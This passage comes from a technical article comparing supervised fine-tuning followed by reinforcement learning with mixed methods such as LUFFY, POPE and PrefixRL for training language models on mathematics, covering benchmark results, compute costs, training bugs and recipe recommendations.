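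The scores for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT come from their original papers, which used a simpler prompt. Earlier researchers had reported that Llama could not follow the full prompt, but Limozin and colleagues found that it could once it was properly fine-tuned. The prompt probably affects these scores somewhat, but no mixed method scored close to fine-tuning alone with either prompt.

The training rewards help explain the gap. After fine-tuning, Llama began reinforcement learning with a success rate of about 60%. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it never got above 30% in 500 steps. Some of the 60% may reflect memorization, because the fine-tuning stage had shown the model a solution to each training problem three times. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the model also learned something general.

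Yan and colleagues reported that LUFFY could train Llama when ordinary reinforcement learning failed. The corrected comparison doesn't contradict this, but suggests fine-tuning on the traces first would have helped much more.

### Why imitating first may work better

Limozin and colleagues argue that mixed methods have to teach the model mathematics and refine that skill at the same time. At first, most of the model's own attempts fail, and expert text is only a small part of each group. Fine-tuning teaches the basic skills faster, and the model's own attempts then earn plenty of reward.

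The settings suggest that LUFFY also imitates expert traces much less strongly than fine-tuning does. Setlur and colleagues list its learning rate as one millionth, which is typical of reinforcement learning, while the corrected fine-tuning used a rate 50 times as high. Policy shaping gives each expert token at most a quarter of its fine-tuning weight, and the advantage reduces it further. LUFFY trains on each problem about 1.4 times on average, compared with three times in fine-tuning.

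If weak imitation is the problem, a mixed method should improve when it imitates strongly at the start. The version of CHORD that reduces the expert's influence during training is in effect a gradual form of the two-stage recipe, and it beat LUFFY on all three competition exams. In HPT's experiments, plain fine-tuning on expert text also matched or beat an off-policy reinforcement-learning update.

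The two-stage runs also weaken the argument that mixed methods work better because they keep entropy high. Entropy stayed fairly constant during reinforcement learning on both models, even though the groups contained no expert text. On Qwen, solutions shortened from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 while the reward continued to rise.

### What the two recipes cost

Limozin and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations for the short two-stage run and for two of the mixed methods. The table adds an estimate for the 500-step run, calculated with the same formula.

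| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Operations, in units of $10^{19}$ | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 3.6 | 55.6 |
| LUFFY | 6.7 | 50.1 in the original paper |
| ReLIFT | 8.8 | 48.8 in the new run |
| Fine-tuning, then 500 steps | 14.5 | 57.0 |

The short run of the two-stage recipe beat LUFFY by 5.5 points with about 55% of the compute, which supports the claim that the recipe needs less compute. The longer run gave the best result, 6.9 points above LUFFY, but it used about 2.2 times as much compute as LUFFY, so the two weren't compared at equal compute. It scored only 1.4 points higher than the short run, which used five times the learning rate in its reinforcement-learning stage.

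Fine-tuning takes little compute because the model does not have to generate the solutions. Three passes over a trace take slightly more compute than two reinforcement-learning attempts of the same length, and in reinforcement learning the model makes eight attempts each time it visits a problem.

This advantage disappears if the trainer has to find the traces by sampling. Sampling 1,000 attempts to find one solution takes about as much compute as 31 such visits.

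### The case against fine-tuning on hard problems

In the POPE experiments, Qu and colleagues tried two kinds of fine-tuning on solutions to their hard problems. One used the full reference solutions, many of them written by people. The other used the same short prefixes as POPE, each followed by a successful completion from the model itself. The table shows percentage accuracy without guidance.

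| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on prefixes and the model's completions | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |

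Fine-tuning on full solutions lowered the model's AIME score by 14 points. On the hard set, the fine-tuned model scored 2.0%, slightly above the starting model but far below the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues argue that copying solutions in a style so different from the model's own disrupts its way of reasoning.

It is unclear whether the two fine-tuning rows include reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues introduce the methods as fine-tuning followed by standard reinforcement learning, but later describe adding reinforcement learning as a further experiment. If the rows show fine-tuning alone, comparing them with the 13.6% result is unfair, because only the model behind that result was also trained with reinforcement learning.

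In a further, more informative experiment, Qu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a model fine-tuned with prefixes and its own completions. The model's entropy collapsed, and it solved far fewer hard problems than a model trained with POPE, and practically no more than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They don't report the same experiment for a model fine-tuned on the full human solutions.

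They explain that fine-tuning for several passes makes the model memorize the solutions and stop exploring, while stopping early leaves it unable to write reliably in either style. However, they used three passes with 128 examples per update, so 256 problems with one solution each would give only six updates. That seems too few to memorize many solutions, so either the fine-tuning set was larger or something else caused much of the damage.

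The PrefixRL experiments are a stronger test because reinforcement learning clearly followed fine-tuning. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same 1,000 solutions that supplied PrefixRL's prefixes, then applied reinforcement learning. This was the strongest alternative to PrefixRL, but PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy with about half the compute, including the compute used to search for solutions.

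Fine-tuning improved pass@1 after reinforcement learning, but pass@64 began to fall after about 100 steps. This suggests that the model was becoming more reliable on some problems while losing rarer solutions to other problems. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of solutions would partly prevent this but would require a longer search.

### Could the software bugs explain these results?

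Qu and colleagues fine-tuned with TRL, which the DeepSpeed bug can affect only if the trainer moves the optimizer to main memory and splits batches into micro-batches. They do not mention moving the optimizer, so we cannot tell whether the bug affected their runs. Setlur and colleagues do not name their fine-tuning software.

Even if the bug was present, it probably would not explain the whole effect. In the test by Limozin and colleagues, the buggy software made fine-tuning less effective, but the model still scored far above its starting level. In the POPE experiments, fine-tuning lowered the model's AIME score below its starting level. The 45-point gap in training accuracy between PrefixRL and the best alternative on Llama is also much larger than the 5.7-point drop the two bugs caused in the controlled test, although the size of the effect could differ between set-ups.

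### Explaining the disagreement

The experiments differ in almost every part of the set-up that might matter.

| | Corrected two-stage recipe | POPE's baselines | PrefixRL's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | About 46,000 | 256, if there was one per problem | 1,000 |
| Author of the solutions | DeepSeek-R1 | People or a stronger model, and in one version partly the model itself | Usually the model itself |
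| Problems | Many difficulties | Failed in all of 128 attempts | Failed in all of 512 attempts |
| Model before this fine-tuning | Not yet trained to reason at length | Already able to write long reasoning | Already fine-tuned on long reasoning |
| Entropy in later reinforcement learning | Fairly constant | Collapsed | Fell as low as 0.01 |

The style of the reference solutions explains some of the disagreement. When Qu and colleagues replaced most of each reference solution with the model's own writing, pass@1 on the hard set rose from 2.0% to 5.1%. AIME pass@1 recovered only 4 of the 14 points it had lost, though pass@16 returned to the starting model's level. PrefixRL's baseline used long solutions in the model's own style and still lost most of its entropy, so short human solutions can't be the only problem.

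The number of solutions probably matters too. A model trained on 46,000 traces sees the same methods used in many problems, so it is more likely to learn them in general form. With only a few hundred, it can reduce the loss by memorizing the particular texts. In the BREAD experiments, fine-tuning on 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions lowered MATH accuracy, which shows that long model-written traces can also do harm when there are few of them, though the fine-tuned model was very small.

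Those small sets also contained only difficult problems, so the effects of quantity and difficulty are hard to separate. Solutions to easier problems may help a model learn the expert's style through steps it can already follow. Fine-tuning on them also leaves more problems on which reinforcement learning can improve the model. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 and 10,000 traces, using only hard problems in one pair of runs and a mixture of easy and hard problems in another.

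The models also differed in ability before training, though this gets less attention. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 19.0 on the six mathematics benchmarks, so DeepSeek-R1's traces could teach it a new way to reason. Qwen3-4B-Instruct already solved 48% of AIME 2025 problems in one attempt, so copying a few short solutions could harm it much more. This explanation seems at least as plausible as the others, but no experiment has isolated the effect of initial ability.

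### Guidance after a sound fine-tuning stage

The two approaches can also work in sequence. A trainer could fine-tune on a broad set of long traces, find the problems the model still can't solve, and use prefixes only for those. Limozin and colleagues leave open whether a mixed stage would add anything after correct fine-tuning. They note that the developers of the mixed methods they examined did not report this experiment, since those methods are meant to replace the two-stage recipe.

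PrefixRL is close to this experiment because Setlur and colleagues selected its hard problems only after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to reason at length. They trained the model for five passes on long solutions from OpenThoughtsV3, a public collection of reasoning traces, and kept the earliest checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out examples.

For Llama, prefixes helped more on the problems that remained hard after broad fine-tuning than another round of fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions did. Because the model had already been broadly fine-tuned, the result doesn't show that prefixes are better than fine-tuning in general, so it fits well with the success of the two-stage recipe on 46,000 traces.

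A more complete experiment would train the corrected model of Limozin and colleagues in two runs with equal compute, one using ordinary reinforcement learning and the other adding prefixes. The test should include hard problems that neither run trained on. LUFFY's training set may not contain enough problems that are hard for Qwen, which succeeded in more than 80% of its attempts at the start of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 had solved every problem in that set within 8,192 tokens, so the experiment would need a harder collection with its own reference solutions.

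### Choosing a recipe for two data sets

For a trainer with 46,000 long traces and a 7B model that has not yet learned to reason at length, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is the better starting point. Fine-tuning for three passes over the traces in batches of 64 takes about 2,160 updates and accounts for two thirds of the short run's compute.

Before training starts, the trainer can process a small batch both whole and in micro-batches and compare the gradients that reach the optimizer. The gradients should match apart from rounding errors. The batch should contain solutions of very different lengths, or the loss-averaging bug may not show up.

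After fine-tuning, 50 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning are a sensible first test. If accuracy on held-out problems is still rising, the trainer can continue. Problems that the model still fails to solve in 128 attempts are then candidates for prefixes, which the trainer can cut from the traces it already has.

If a trainer has only 256 hard problems with human solutions, and a model such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct that already reasons at length, fine-tuning directly on the solutions is likely a poor choice, given the loss on AIME and the small gain on the hard set. A better plan is to run ordinary reinforcement learning on the problems as a baseline and compare it with POPE, which mixes problems that include a short solution prefix with the same problems without one.

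If the model can't yet write long solutions, the 256 human solutions are unlikely to teach it how. The trainer can first fine-tune it on a large public collection of long traces, as Setlur and colleagues did with Llama, and then test it on the 256 problems again. Some may no longer need guidance, and the human solutions can supply prefixes for the rest.
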